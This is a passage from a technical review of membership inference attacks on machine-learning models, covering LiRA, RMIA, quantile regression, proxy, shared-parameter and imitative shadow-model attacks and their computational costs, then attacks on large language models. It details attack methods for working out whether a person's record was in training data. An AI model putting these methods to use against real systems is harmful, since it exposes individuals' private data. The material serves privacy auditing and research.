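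An outside attacker can't easily exploit this saving. Choi and colleagues assumed an attacker who could choose which records went into the training set and had an oracle that supplied memorisation scores. In practice they estimated the scores by training models on many random subsets of the data, which is almost the same procedure as LiRA and takes just as much computation. To reduce the computation, they tried software that detects unusual inputs, but its scores didn't correlate with memorisation. The result is more useful to an auditor, who can plant mislabelled or out-of-place records in the training data and then check for them with a few models.

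### Shadow models that differ from the target

A shadow model is only informative if training on a record affects it much as it would affect the target. Suppose an attacker trains the shadow models too briefly. For the dog photograph, their average log-odds are 1 without the photograph and 3 with it, when the correct values are 2 and 5. The standard deviation is 1 in every case. About 16% of targets trained without the photograph reach log-odds of 3 or more. With the correct averages, a value of 3 gives a likelihood ratio of 0.22, which is evidence against membership, but with the attacker's averages it gives 7.4, which is evidence for membership.

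LiRA's developers tested how much such mismatches matter by having the attacker guess parts of the target's training recipe wrong. They used 64 shadow models with a shared variance on CIFAR-10 and measured the TPR at an FPR of 0.1%.

- **Architecture:** They tried three plain convolutional networks and three wide residual networks of different sizes. The attack worked best when the shadow models had the target's architecture, but a similar network of a different width did almost as well.
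- **Optimiser:** This is the rule that updates the parameters during training. Switching between three common ones made very little difference.
- **Augmentation:** Wrong guesses about how the owner had altered the training pictures did the most harm. The attacker uses this guess twice, first to train the shadow models and then to choose which altered copies of a picture to query.

Attacks on the ResNet-34 that another developer had released found 5% of members with 34-layer shadow models and 4% with 18-layer or 50-layer ones.

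Training 18-layer shadow models instead of 34-layer ones would roughly halve the attacker's computation but lose a fifth of the members found. Training fewer models seems to be a better way to save computation. On CIFAR-10, going from 256 shadow models to 64 saves three quarters of the computation, and the gains from adding models were already shrinking by 64. The two results come from different networks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

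The mismatch tests probably understate how much a mismatch hurts a real attacker, because the researchers set each threshold using the records' true membership. If a mismatch raises every record's score by the same amount, the measured TPR doesn't change because the ranking stays the same. But an attacker who sets the threshold from the shadow models alone will flag far too many non-members. Jebreel and Sánchez found that even without a mismatch, such a threshold can produce many more false positives than the attacker planned for.

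Neither training length nor accuracy varied on its own in these tests, so they don't show whether a much less accurate shadow model would work. The closest evidence comes from Du and colleagues, whose imitative models are first trained to copy the target's outputs and then trained further on data that include the candidate records. Cutting this second stage from 20 passes over the data to 10 lowered the adaptive attack's TPR on CIFAR-10 by about a third, from 3.61% to 2.35%, at an FPR of 0.1%. Extending it to 100 passes raised the TPR only to 3.68%. An ordinary shadow model doesn't start as a copy of the target, so training it too little could lower the TPR by more or less than this.

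Du and colleagues also tried imitative models with a different architecture from the target's, and the attack performed only slightly worse on CIFAR-100. This result may not extend to ordinary shadow models, which aren't trained to match the target's outputs. Du and colleagues point out that such training makes the two models behave alike whatever their internal structure.

On this evidence, an attacker who can accept a moderate drop in attack performance can use a somewhat smaller network of the same family as a shadow model. If the shadow models are much less accurate, or trained for a fraction of the time, the attacker would have to measure the drop on a practice target.

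### When the attacker's data come from elsewhere

Shadow models also need training data. An attacker who wants to know whether a hospital trained its model on someone's record may only have records from another hospital, with different patients and equipment.

LiRA is no less effective when the attacker's records are separate from the target's training data, as long as they come from the same population. Its developers found that records from a different population weaken it. They tested a non-adaptive attack with 128 shadow models on CINIC-10, which combines CIFAR-10 with 210,000 ImageNet pictures of the same ten kinds of object. When the target trained on CIFAR-10 and the shadow models trained only on the ImageNet pictures, the true positive rate at low false positive rates fell.

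The AUC, by contrast, was much higher with the mismatched data, and the researchers couldn't explain why. Anyone who judged the attack by AUC alone would have concluded that the mismatch made it stronger.

Du and colleagues tested the same mismatch with their imitative attack. TPR at an FPR of 0.1% again fell markedly, while overall accuracy fell less. They suggest that errors compound because the models imitate the target less well on unfamiliar data and the attacker's records also represent the candidates less well. Both experiments used pictures of the same ten classes, so they don't show how well an attack would work with a larger mismatch, such as that between records from a children's hospital and a nursing home.

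### How much data an attacker may need

Training more shadow models doesn't require more data, because an attacker can draw every training set from the same pool. If each model trains on a random half of the pool, a pool twice the size of the target's training set is enough for 16 models or for 1,024. In *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing*, Haghifam, Smith and Ullman (2025) proved that in one simple setting, an attacker with so little data can't match one who knows the population perfectly.

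In that setting, the "model" is just an average. Every record is a list of measurements drawn from a multivariate normal distribution, the version of the bell curve for several quantities at once. The owner averages the records, adds random noise and publishes the result. Four quantities matter:

- *n* is the number of records in the owner's training set.
- *d* is the number of measurements in each record.
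- ρ (rho) is the size of the added noise, as a multiple of the natural spread of the records.
- *m* is the number of reference records that the attacker has from the same population.

An attacker who knows the population exactly can measure how far a record leans in the same direction as the published average. To do this, they subtract the population mean from both, rescale the measurements so that each varies independently by one unit, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. For a non-member, the total is 0 on average, with a standard deviation of √(*d*(1/*n* + ρ²)). A member contributed a share of 1/*n* to the average, which raises the expected total to *d*/*n*. Dividing this shift by the standard deviation gives the strength of the signal:

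signal = √(*d* / (*n* + *n*²ρ²))

The attack therefore starts to work when *d* reaches about *n* + *n*²ρ². With fewer measurements per record, even a fully informed attacker fails.

Haghifam and colleagues proved that the same expression sets how much data the attacker needs. Even when *d* is large enough for a fully informed attacker to succeed, an attacker who knows the population only through reference records needs *m* to be at least on the order of *n* + *n*²ρ². This holds even if success means only a TPR of at least 51% with an FPR of at most 49%. More measurements per record don't reduce the requirement.

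With 10,000 training records and noise a tenth as large as the natural spread, *n*²ρ² is 1,000,000. The attacker would need on the order of a million reference records, about 100 times as many as the owner used. Without added noise, the requirement falls to about *n* records, the same number the owner used. The requirement far exceeds the size of the training set only when ρ is well above 1/√*n*, so that the added noise is much larger than the ordinary sampling error of the average.

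The rescaling step is the difficult part because it requires the covariance, which describes how much each measurement varies and how the measurements vary together. An attacker who knows the covariance and lacks only the mean needs about *n* or 1/ρ² reference records, whichever is smaller. In the example above, that is 100 records instead of a million. An attacker who doesn't know the covariance can estimate it from about *d* reference records. When *d* is just large enough for a fully informed attack to work, it is about *n* + *n*²ρ², so this method matches the theorem's minimum up to a constant factor. When *d* is much larger, the method uses more records than that minimum, and the true requirement is unknown.

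The theorem doesn't show that attacks on neural networks need *n*² records. LiRA identifies some members of CIFAR-10 using a pool about twice the size of the training set. The theorem also doesn't concern computation, so it sets no minimum number of shadow models. Even for averages, Haghifam and colleagues didn't find a single publishing method that resists every attacker with limited data. Their proof covers a range of populations, each with its own method, because the owner shapes the noise to match the population's covariance.

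For Haghifam and colleagues, the main practical lesson is that existing attacks make little use of data. A typical attack computes a score without reference to the population and uses the reference records only to set the threshold for a suspicious score. About *n* records are enough for that, and more don't help. In the setting of the theorem, an attacker with far more data can succeed where every attack limited to about *n* records fails. If neural networks behave similarly, audits that rely on today's shadow-model attacks underestimate what a well-informed attacker could learn, and training more shadow models on the same pool of records wouldn't fix this.

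## Attacks that need fewer models or none

Most of the computation in LiRA goes into training 256 shadow models. Attacks that need less computation train no shadow models, extract more information from a few, reuse existing ones for records that arrive later, or train many at once. The strongest of these attacks trains a few models to copy the target.

### The loss threshold

Yeom and colleagues proposed an attack that requires no model training. The attacker queries the target with records known to be non-members and sets a loss threshold that would flag only a chosen share of them as members, such as 0.1%. Testing each candidate record then takes one query. Because the threshold comes from the target's own outputs, the false positive rate is close to the chosen share if the attacker has enough non-members.

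On other datasets, as on CIFAR-10, the attack has fair average accuracy but fails at low false positive rates. Du and colleagues found that it classified 75.1% of CIFAR-100 records correctly, compared with 67.4% for non-adaptive LiRA with 256 shadow models. *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri, 2023) reports AUCs between 0.58 and 0.76 for it on four image datasets. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, the attack found 0.01% of members on all four, the same as random flagging.

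The loss threshold can still save work as a first pass. In their study of cascading attacks, Du and colleagues used it to pick out near-certain records, then trained shadow models to classify the rest.

### Quantile regression

A single threshold fails because some records get high confidence from any competent model. Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Membership Inference Attacks via Quantile Regression*, give each record its own threshold, as LiRA does, but predict the threshold with one regression model:

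1. The attacker gathers records that the target didn't train on and queries the target with each. The score is the gap between the target's raw outputs for the correct class and for the strongest wrong class.
2. The attacker trains a model that takes a record and predicts a high quantile of the scores of non-members like it. For an FPR of 0.1%, this is the value that 99.9% of them stay below.
3. The attacker flags a candidate if its score reaches the predicted value.

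The regression model learns quantiles by minimising the pinball loss, which penalises errors in one direction more than in the other. For a planned false positive rate α, a predicted threshold *q* and an actual score *s*, the loss is

α(*q* − *s*) if *q* is too high, and (1 − α)(*s* − *q*) if *q* is too low.

With α at 0.1%, the loss penalises a threshold that is too low 999 times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount. Training therefore pushes the threshold up until only about 0.1% of non-members exceed it. Bertran and colleagues proved that a model that fully minimises this loss has exactly the planned FPR over the whole population, though not for every record.

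The attacker doesn't need to know the target's architecture, since the regression model only has to predict the target's scores. Bertran and colleagues used the same pretrained image network against every image classifier they attacked. However, the regression model can only learn about a photograph from others that resemble it, because it uses one target's scores on many records. LiRA uses many models' scores on the same record.

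One attack took about 30 minutes of GPU time on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 and 16 hours on ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Searching for good training settings raised these times to 4 and 128 hours. Four hours is enough to train about seven CIFAR-10 shadow models at the speed Du and colleagues measured, so on small datasets the search cancels much of the time saved. The best settings were similar across all three datasets, so later attackers may be able to skip the search. An attacker can use the regression model on any number of records but must train a new one for each target model.

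The attack's results depend heavily on the dataset. Bertran and colleagues report precision with equal numbers of members and non-members, which can be converted to a TPR. At an FPR of 0.1%, the attack found about 28% of members on ImageNet, compared with 8% for LiRA with eight shadow models. On CIFAR-10 it found about 0.2%, compared with 1.5% for LiRA with eight. On tabular data, including census data, where the target models were collections of decision trees, it performed about as well as LiRA with 16 to 64 shadow models.

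In all of Bertran and colleagues' experiments, the attack whose thresholds had the lowest pinball loss was also the strongest, so minimising that loss seems to be a sound objective. On CIFAR, that attack was LiRA. They suspect that the 25,000 available training pictures were too few for their regression model to reach a loss as low.

Zarifzadeh and colleagues later got much weaker results on ImageNet. Quantile regression found 0.06% of members at an FPR of 0.01%, while LiRA with up to four shadow models did no better than chance. The original quantile regression experiments imply that the attack finds 28% of members at an FPR of 0.1%. The two groups attacked different target models, and their results differ too much to treat either figure as typical.

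### RMIA and a handful of shadow models

Zarifzadeh and colleagues keep the shadow models but need far fewer of them. Their Robust Membership Inference Attack (RMIA) asks whether the target favours a candidate record more than it favours other records from the population. For a record *x*, it first computes

relative confidence(*x*) = target's confidence in the correct class / average confidence of the shadow models

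It does the same for each of many population records *z* that weren't in the training set. The membership score is the share of these records that the candidate beats by a factor of at least γ:

score(*x*) = share of *z* for which relative confidence(*x*) / relative confidence(*z*) ≥ γ

Suppose the target gives a candidate photograph a confidence of 98.9% and the shadow models average 90%. The candidate's relative confidence is 1.10. A comparison photograph with 97% from the target and an average of 96% from the shadow models has a relative confidence of 1.01. With γ set to 1, the candidate passes this comparison because its relative confidence is higher. If it passes 995 of 1,000 comparisons, its score is 0.995. Flagging every record with at least that score gives an expected FPR of 0.5%, so an attacker can plan the FPR in advance.

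In the non-adaptive version, where no shadow model has trained on the candidate, the attacker scales up the average to make up for this.

RMIA needs few models because it estimates only an average for each record. LiRA also needs the spread, which is much harder to estimate from a few values. RMIA instead uses population records to measure how much relative confidence varies among non-members. This takes extra queries, but the attacker can use the same population records for every candidate. On CIFAR-10, the attack did almost as well with 2,500 of these records as with 25,000.

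The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 members that each attack found at an FPR of 0.01% in the experiments by Zarifzadeh and colleagues.

| Shadow models | Non-adaptive LiRA | Adaptive LiRA | Non-adaptive RMIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48% | not possible | 1.19% |
| 2 | 0.67% | 0.76% | 1.71% |
| 4 | 0.97% | 1.38% | 2.91% |
| 127 (254 if adaptive) | 1.37% | 3.39% | 4.18% |

RMIA with four models performed almost as well as adaptive LiRA with 254. Extra models still help RMIA, though the gain barely shows in the AUC. Going from 1 to 127 models raised the AUC only from 0.69 to 0.72 but multiplied the TPR by 3.5.

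An attacker may not need to train even those few models. Zarifzadeh and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 models using shadow models trained on CINIC-10, to simulate an attacker who finds ready-made models. This weakened every attack, but with two shadow models, RMIA's AUC was up to 25% higher than LiRA's.

Other researchers haven't consistently reproduced RMIA's lead. Du and colleagues compared the non-adaptive attacks in two papers, measuring TPR at an FPR of 0.1%. In their cascading-attack paper, RMIA's TPR was higher than LiRA's on CIFAR-10 (2.60% vs. 0.78%) but lower on CIFAR-100 (6.64% vs. 8.56%). In their imitative-attack paper, RMIA's TPR was lower on CIFAR-10 (0.83% vs. 0.94%) but higher on CIFAR-100 (3.59% vs. 2.71%). In the second paper they ran the older attacks with default settings, which they acknowledge may not suit every dataset. The amount of training data and the target networks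 also varied between experiments.

In their study of the imitative attack, Du and colleagues list a runtime of about 80 hours for RMIA on CIFAR-10, but they trained 128 shadow models for it. At the same speed, four models would take about two and a half hours.

### Proxy records

Non-adaptive LiRA has no shadow models trained on the candidate, so it lacks the "with" curve. The Proxy Membership Inference Attack (PMIA), which Du and colleagues introduced alongside the cascading attack, estimates that curve from other records. The attacker trains 256 shadow models in advance, as for LiRA. When a candidate arrives, the attacker finds similar records in their own data and builds the "with" curve from the confidence of shadow models trained on those records. The "without" curve comes from the shadow models' confidence on the candidate itself, and the attacker computes a likelihood ratio as usual.

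A similar record can be any record of the same class, or one of the ten pictures that a pretrained image model places closest to the candidate. Using same-class proxies worked clearly better than using every record the attacker had. Choosing the closest pictures improved the results further on CIFAR-100 but not on MNIST, where digits of the same class are already much alike.

PMIA initially takes about as much computing time as non-adaptive LiRA. In the imitative study, PMIA took 143.1 hours on CIFAR-10 and LiRA took 142.3. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, PMIA identified 1.84% of members, compared with 0.94% for LiRA. On shopping records, it identified 2.28%, compared with 0.06%. PMIA saves time relative to an adaptive attacker, who would have to train another 256 models for each new batch.

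Proxies can't fully replace models trained on the candidate. On CIFAR-100, PMIA found 5.0% of members and adaptive LiRA found 18.0%, although the adaptive attacker had the advantage of training on the pool that contained the target's data. A record that is unusual for its class may respond to training quite differently from its proxies, and unusual records are often the most exposed.

### Shadow models that share parameters

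Another approach is to reduce the computation needed to produce each shadow model. Bai, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Efficient Inference Attacks*, first tried to double their number of shadow models by copying the ones they had already trained and randomly deleting some of the copies' weights. The altered copies added little, because they had the same training data as the originals and behaved too much like them.

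SHAPOOL trains many shadow models as parts of one large network. It uses a mixture of experts, in which a layer contains several interchangeable sub-networks, called experts, and each input passes through one expert per layer. Four layers of four experts give 4⁴ = 256 possible routes through the network, each with the target's architecture. Routes share experts, so training one route also partly trains others.

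Bai and colleagues use the routes through a mixture of experts as shadow models. They assign records to routes at random and keep the assignment fixed, so the attacker knows which records each route trained on. An ordinary mixture of experts would make poor shadow models because it sends each input to whichever experts handle it best. They also add penalties that discourage routes from producing similar outputs. Each route sees fewer records than an independent shadow model would, so they then train the selected routes a little more on about 10% of the data.

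For adaptive LiRA on CIFAR-10 with a wide residual network, 128 independent shadow models took 141.6 hours to train. Four SHAPOOL networks, with 64 routes from each, took 18.1 hours, about as long as 16 independent models. At a false positive rate of 1%, the attack found 13% of members with either set. Across the datasets and architectures tested with LiRA, SHAPOOL made training 7.7 times as fast on average. The attack found fewer members in some combinations, with the largest drop from 36% to 31% on CIFAR-100.

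Most of these measurements use an FPR of 1%, which is high for a serious attack. The one comparison at 0.1%, with RMIA on CIFAR-100, showed almost no drop in performance. Sharing experts could still weaken the attack at very low FPRs, because an expert trained on a record along one route keeps some trace of it when other routes use that expert. The models counted as "without" the record may therefore not be entirely free of it. SHAPOOL also requires the attacker to rebuild the architecture as a mixture of experts and to have plenty of data.

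### Distilled shadow models

An attacker can also train shadow models on the target's outputs, which none of the shadow-model attacks so far do. In this method, called distillation, the shadow model learns to reproduce the target's output probabilities. If the target gives a picture probabilities of 80% for cat and 15% for dog, the shadow model trains towards those values instead of the label "cat".

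Distillation spares the attacker from labelling data, because the shadow models learn from the target's outputs. In *Optimizing membership inference attacks against low self-influence samples by distilled shadow models*, Xu and Tan (2025) present this as a main advantage for attackers who have only unlabelled data. They also replace LiRA's bell curves with a small neural network. To train it, the attacker builds a practice target whose members are known, distils shadow models from that target, and teaches the network to separate members from non-members. Because this requires a second set of shadow models, Xu and Tan halve the number in each set to keep the total number of models the same.

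Distillation alone saves only a modest amount of computation. In experiments by Du and colleagues, GLiRA, a version of non-adaptive LiRA with distilled shadow models, took 72.6 hours on CIFAR-10. The saving came from training 128 models instead of 256. At an FPR of 0.1%, GLiRA found 0.90% of members, about the same as LiRA. Du and colleagues argue that ordinary distillation captures only how the target treats records it hasn't seen, so the attacker still has nothing that represents how the target treats members.

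### The imitative attack

The imitative attack by Du and colleagues adds models that represent members. In the non-adaptive setting it works as follows:

1. The attacker queries the target with their own records and selects the 100 in each class with the lowest loss. These are the pivot records.
2. The attacker draws a random sample of their data and trains a model on it, first with the correct labels and then to match the target's outputs. This "out" model imitates how the target treats non-members.
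3. The attacker continues training on the pivot records with their correct labels. The resulting "in" model shows how a model like the target treats records it has trained on.
4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3 to obtain ten pairs of models.
5. For each candidate, the attacker averages the scores that the ten "out" models give it, and the scores that the ten "in" models give pivot records of the same class.
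6. The attacker queries the target about the candidate and checks which of the two averages its score is closer to.

The two versions of the paper differ on step 3. In the preprint, the "in" model starts from the finished "out" model, while in the published version it starts from the model as it was when training on correct labels ended. Both versions report the same attack results.

To match the outputs in step 2, the attacker minimises a weighted sum of squared differences between the logarithms of the two models' probabilities:

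imitation loss = Σ *w*ᵢ (log *p*ᵢ − log *t*ᵢ)²

Here *p*ᵢ is the imitative model's probability for class *i* and *t*ᵢ is the target's. The weights are largest for the correct class and the wrong class with the highest target probability, since the score depends on the gap between those two. With ten classes, each of the two gets about 25% of the weight and each of the others about 6%. Using equal weights instead lowered the TPR on CIFAR-10 from 3.42% to 3.14% at an FPR of 0.1%.

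The comparison in step 6 uses squared distances. If *s* is the target's score on the candidate,

membership score = (*s* − "out" average)² − (*s* − "in" average)²

In the earlier dog photograph example, models trained without the photograph averaged 2, models trained with it averaged 5, and the target's value was 4.5. The membership score is 2.5² − 0.5² = 6, so the target looks much more like a model that trained on the photograph. If both groups have a standard deviation of 1, half of this score is the natural logarithm of LiRA's likelihood ratio, so the ratio is e³, or about 20, as before. The attacker doesn't need to estimate a standard deviation for each record to compute the score.

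An adaptive attacker doesn't need pivots, because the "in" average comes from models trained on the candidate itself.

On CIFAR-10 the adaptive attack took 6.96 hours, about as long as training 12 or 13 ordinary shadow models, while LiRA took 142.43 hours. At the strictest setting it found 2.33% of members, compared with LiRA's 1.30%. At an FPR of 0.1% its lead was smaller, with 3.61% against 2.60%. The non-adaptive attack had a larger lead at that rate, finding 3.42% of members compared with 0.94% for LiRA and 1.84% for PMIA. It took 6.72 hours.

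The preprint gives the strictest setting as an FPR of 0.001%, and the published version gives it as 0%. The CIFAR-10 test has 10,000 non-members, so a single false positive would make the FPR 0.01%. Both labels must therefore mean that the attack flagged no non-members. A threshold just above the highest of 10,000 non-member scores would wrongly flag about one in 10,000 new non-members on average, so an attacker should expect an FPR nearer 0.01% than 0.001% in practice.

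The saving in computation has two drawbacks. First, the attacker must query the target about their own records as well as the candidates. If they alter the pictures afresh on each training pass, they must query the target about every altered copy, and the number of queries could become very large. Second, the attacker's models are useful against only one target. An attacker with many targets that share a recipe could prepare non-adaptive LiRA once, in 142 hours, and reuse it against all of them. The imitative attack takes that long for 21 targets, although LiRA would still find fewer members of each target's training set.

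### Why copying the target replaces brute force

Ordinary shadow models differ because they train on different samples and start from different random parameters. LiRA needs many of them to measure this variation, but some of the variation is irrelevant to the attack because the attacker can tell from the target's outputs what kind of model the target is.

Du and colleagues explain the advantage with the law of total variance. Let *z* be the score that a shadow model gives the candidate, and *o* the outputs that the attacker has observed from the target. Then

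Var(*z*) = E[Var(*z* | *o*)] + Var(E[*z* | *o*])

All possible shadow models can be grouped so that those in each group give the same outputs on the attacker's records. The first term on the right is the average variance within a group, and the second is the variance between the groups' averages. An attacker who knows the target's group faces only the first. The second term can't be negative, so on average this knowledge reduces the variance or leaves it unchanged.

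Suppose the "with" and "without" averages for a photograph are 3 apart, and each set of scores has a standard deviation of 2. At an FPR of 0.1%, the attack would detect the photograph in about 6% of the models trained on it. Now suppose three quarters of the variance lies between groups of models. The standard deviation within the target's group is then 1, and if the averages are still 3 apart, the detection rate rises to 46%. Training thousands more ordinary shadow models wouldn't achieve this, because it would measure the standard deviation of 2 more precisely without reducing it.

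The law applies to models that share the target's outputs, and ten imperfect copies only approximate those outputs, so it doesn't guarantee that imitative training produces the right group of models. Du and colleagues therefore tested how well 256 imitative models and 256 ordinary shadow models predicted the target's scores on CIFAR-100. For each record, they subtracted the models' average score from the target's score and divided by the models' standard deviation. If the models represent the target well, these values should have a standard deviation of 1. For members, it was 1.02 with imitative models and 2.82 with ordinary shadow models.

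The second figure is strange because a target trained by the same recipe on the same pool is one more draw from the population of shadow models, and should also give a value near 1. Some other difference between the target and the shadow models may have put LiRA at a disadvantage. LiRA was also much stronger in the cascading study, where the adaptive attack found 8.45% of CIFAR-10 members at an FPR of 0.1%, instead of 2.60%. The imitative attack's lead over LiRA may therefore be smaller under other conditions.

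Du and colleagues provide cleaner evidence that copying helps by replacing only the imitative attack's training method. The table shows the true positive rate on CIFAR-10 at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| Training method | Non-adaptive | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| Imitative training | 3.42% | 3.61% |
| Ordinary distillation | 2.46% | 2.78% |
| Ordinary shadow training | 1.46% | 1.78% |

Using the target's outputs roughly doubled the share of members found. But the non-adaptive version beat LiRA's 0.94% even with ordinary shadow training, so the pivot records and the simpler scoring must also help.

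Copying the target also takes far less time than cascading. In seven hours, one round of the imitative attack identified 2.33% of CIFAR-10 members without a false positive. LiRA needed nine cascading rounds and 1,281 hours to reach a similar 2.53%. Cascading the imitative attack for nine rounds took 60.5 hours and raised its result only to 2.60%.

### Costs side by side

All figures in the first table come from the imitative study and cover CIFAR-10 and one type of network. The attacks used 10,000 training images per model and a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

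| Attack | Models trained | Hours on one A100 | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Non-adaptive** | | | |
| Loss threshold | 0 | Not reported | 0.00% |
| Imitative attack | 10 pairs | 6.7 | 3.42% |
| GLiRA | 128 | 72.6 | 0.90% |
| RMIA, large budget | 128 | 79.8 | 0.83% |
| LiRA | 256 | 142.3 | 0.94% |
| PMIA | 256 | 143.1 | 1.84% |
| **Adaptive** | | | |
| Imitative attack | 10 pairs | 7.0 | 3.61% |
| RMIA, large budget | 128 | 80.0 | 0.64% |
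| LiRA | 256 | 142.4 | 2.60% |

Du and colleagues tested RMIA with small budgets only on MNIST, and didn't test quantile regression or SHAPOOL. The CIFAR-10 results for these three attacks in the second table come from Bertran and colleagues, Zarifzadeh and colleagues, and Bai and colleagues. The three papers use different target models and false positive rates, so each result is comparable only with the LiRA result in the same row.

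| Attack | Models trained | Hours | TPR | LiRA in the same study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile regression | 1, plus tuning | 0.5, or 4 with tuning | About 0.2% at 0.1% FPR | About 1.5% with 8 models |
| Non-adaptive RMIA, small budget | 4 | Not reported | 2.91% at 0.01% FPR | 3.39% with 254 models (adaptive) |
| Adaptive LiRA with SHAPOOL | 4 networks with 64 routes each | 18.1 | 13% at 1% FPR | 13% with 128 models in 141.6 hours |

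## Attacks on large language models

An attacker using RMIA can identify some of a CIFAR-10 classifier's training pictures with four shadow models, which take a few hours to train. Training even one shadow model for a large language model can cost the attacker as much as the owner spent on the target.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pre-training, it learns to predict each of billions or trillions of tokens from those before it. Developers often fine-tune the model, or train it further on a much smaller collection, such as a company's emails. The model's loss on a text is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the text's tokens. An attacker who can see these probabilities can therefore use many of the methods used against classifiers.

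The usual estimate of the computation in pre-training is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make the prediction and about four to calculate how to adjust the parameter. Larger models usually train on more text as well. Imitating a model with ten times the parameters and ten times the training tokens takes 100 times as much computation.

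### LiRA on pre-trained models

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) measured what an attacker gains from this spending in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*. They pre-trained more than 4,000 models, ranging from 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on text from C4, a large collection of web pages. The models used the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model.

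The attack was adaptive LiRA with 128 shadow models, using the loss instead of log-odds. In the main experiment, the models trained on each of their texts once, with about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio developers have used to get the best model from a fixed amount of compute. The operation counts below come from the formula above, with about 400 tokens per text.

| Parameters | Training texts | Operations for 128 shadow models | AUC |
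|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.5 million | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | 0.592 |
| 44 million | 2.2 million | 3.0 × 10¹⁹ | 0.620 |
| 85 million | 4.25 million | 1.1 × 10²⁰ | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 7 million | 3.0 × 10²⁰ | 0.678 |
| 302 million | 15.1 million | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 24.4 million | 3.7 × 10²¹ | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 30.2 million | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 50.9 million | 1.6 × 10²² | 0.553 |

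LiRA did better than guessing at every model size, but its AUC stayed below 0.7. Attacking the largest model took about 140 times as much computation as attacking the 85-million-parameter one, and was much less effective. Hayes and colleagues can't fully explain the uneven pattern across sizes. They suspect that small differences between training runs contribute to it, and that a different ratio of tokens to parameters might smooth it out.

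Even LiRA's highest-scoring predictions were often wrong. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest scores against a 140-million-parameter model, 713 were members, compared with half of all candidates. If only 10% of candidates were members, only about 22% of the texts above the same threshold would be members.

Some of LiRA's correct flags also depended on luck. Hayes and colleagues trained a 302-million-parameter model 127 times on the same 500,000 texts, changing only their order. LiRA's AUC stayed close to 0.75 throughout, but at an FPR of 0.1%, about 15% of its correct flags were for texts it flagged in only about half of the models. One likely reason is that models partly forget texts from early in training, so a text's place in the order affects how exposed it is.

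### What more shadow models or more training change

Adding shadow models brought quickly diminishing returns. Against the 140-million-parameter target, going from 2 shadow models to 16 raised LiRA's AUC by 13.3%, from about 0.56 to 0.63. Going from 16 to 128 raised it by another 7.6%, and doubling from 256 to 512 added only 0.2%. The paper's plots give only the number of shadow models trained on the candidate, which is half of each total here. The choice of score mattered almost as much as the number of models. When Hayes and colleagues replaced the loss with the model's averaged raw outputs, the AUC with 128 shadow models fell from 0.678 to 0.576.

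For adaptive attackers, RMIA, which compares each candidate with other texts from the population, was better than LiRA only at intermediate numbers of shadow models. LiRA did better with 2 or 4. With 8, RMIA had an AUC of 0.643 against LiRA's 0.594, but the two were about level with 32, and with 128 LiRA led by 0.678 to 0.658. In a non-adaptive test on a 10-million-parameter model, with about 64 shadow models per text, RMIA did better than LiRA both in AUC and at low false positive rates.

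Repeating the training data helped the attacker far more than adding shadow models. LiRA reached an AUC of 0.620 against a 44-million-parameter model trained once on its full set of texts, and 0.744 against an identical model trained twice on half of the texts, for the same total computation. Over ten passes through the data, the AUC against a 140-million-parameter model rose from 0.573 to 0.797. The gain didn't extend to the lowest false positive rates, where the true positive rate sometimes fell in later passes.

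The amount of training text had a less regular effect. For 140-million-parameter models trained for one pass over 50,000 to 10 million texts, the AUC peaked at 0.753 with about a million texts and fell below 0.7 at both extremes. When Hayes and colleagues fixed the training set at about 8.3 million texts and varied model size, larger models were consistently easier to attack.

### The bill for larger models

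Training the largest model in these experiments on 20.4 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, so training 128 shadow models takes about 1.6 × 10²². An A100 can perform up to 312 trillion operations a second. If training achieves 40% of that, one shadow model takes about 277 hours and costs $540 at the rental price used earlier. All 128 cost about $69,000, 250 times the cost of the CIFAR-10 attack.

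Many language models of this size train on far more text. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI with about a billion parameters. Pre-training it on 4 trillion tokens took about 2.4 × 10²² operations. Repeating that once would take more computation than Hayes and colleagues used to train all 128 of their largest shadow models for a single attack.

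Training a hypothetical large modern model with 400 billion parameters, all active for every token, on 15 trillion tokens would take 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations and cost about $155 million on the same assumptions. LiRA with 128 shadow models would cost about $20 billion, and even RMIA with four would cost $620 million.

Even with enough money, an attacker would struggle to assemble a huge collection of text that resembles the owner's, as *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out. Membership is also ambiguous, because web text is full of copies and near-copies. A non-member text may share long passages with the training data, and a lightly edited member no longer matches the original.

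Small shadow models could in principle stand in for a large target. One with a tenth of the parameters, trained on a tenth of the tokens, would take 1% as much compute to train. Hayes and colleagues used shadow models of the target's own size, so their attacks don't test this. However, they also plotted the losses of three texts in models of 10 million to 302 million parameters. Larger models had lower losses, but the distance between the loss distributions of models trained with and without a text barely changed. Three texts are far too few to rely on, but if this held generally, an attacker could perhaps measure the distance on small models and correct for the difference in overall loss.

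*Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), the closest recent work, trains one attack classifier on many fine-tuned models whose training data the attacker knows, then applies it to other fine-tuned models. The idea is that all models trained to predict the next token should memorise in a similar way, whatever their architecture. An attacker would then not need to train models to imitate each new target. However, the attack still compares the target with its pre-trained base model, so the paper doesn't show that small shadow models work against a large pre-trained model.

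### Attacks without shadow models

Most attacks on pre-trained language models therefore use only the target's own token probabilities. Wu and Cao (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models*, survey the main kinds:

- **Loss:** The attacker applies a loss threshold, as against a classifier. A related version divides the loss by the text's size after compression with the zlib program, because repetitive text is easy to predict whether or not the model trained on it.
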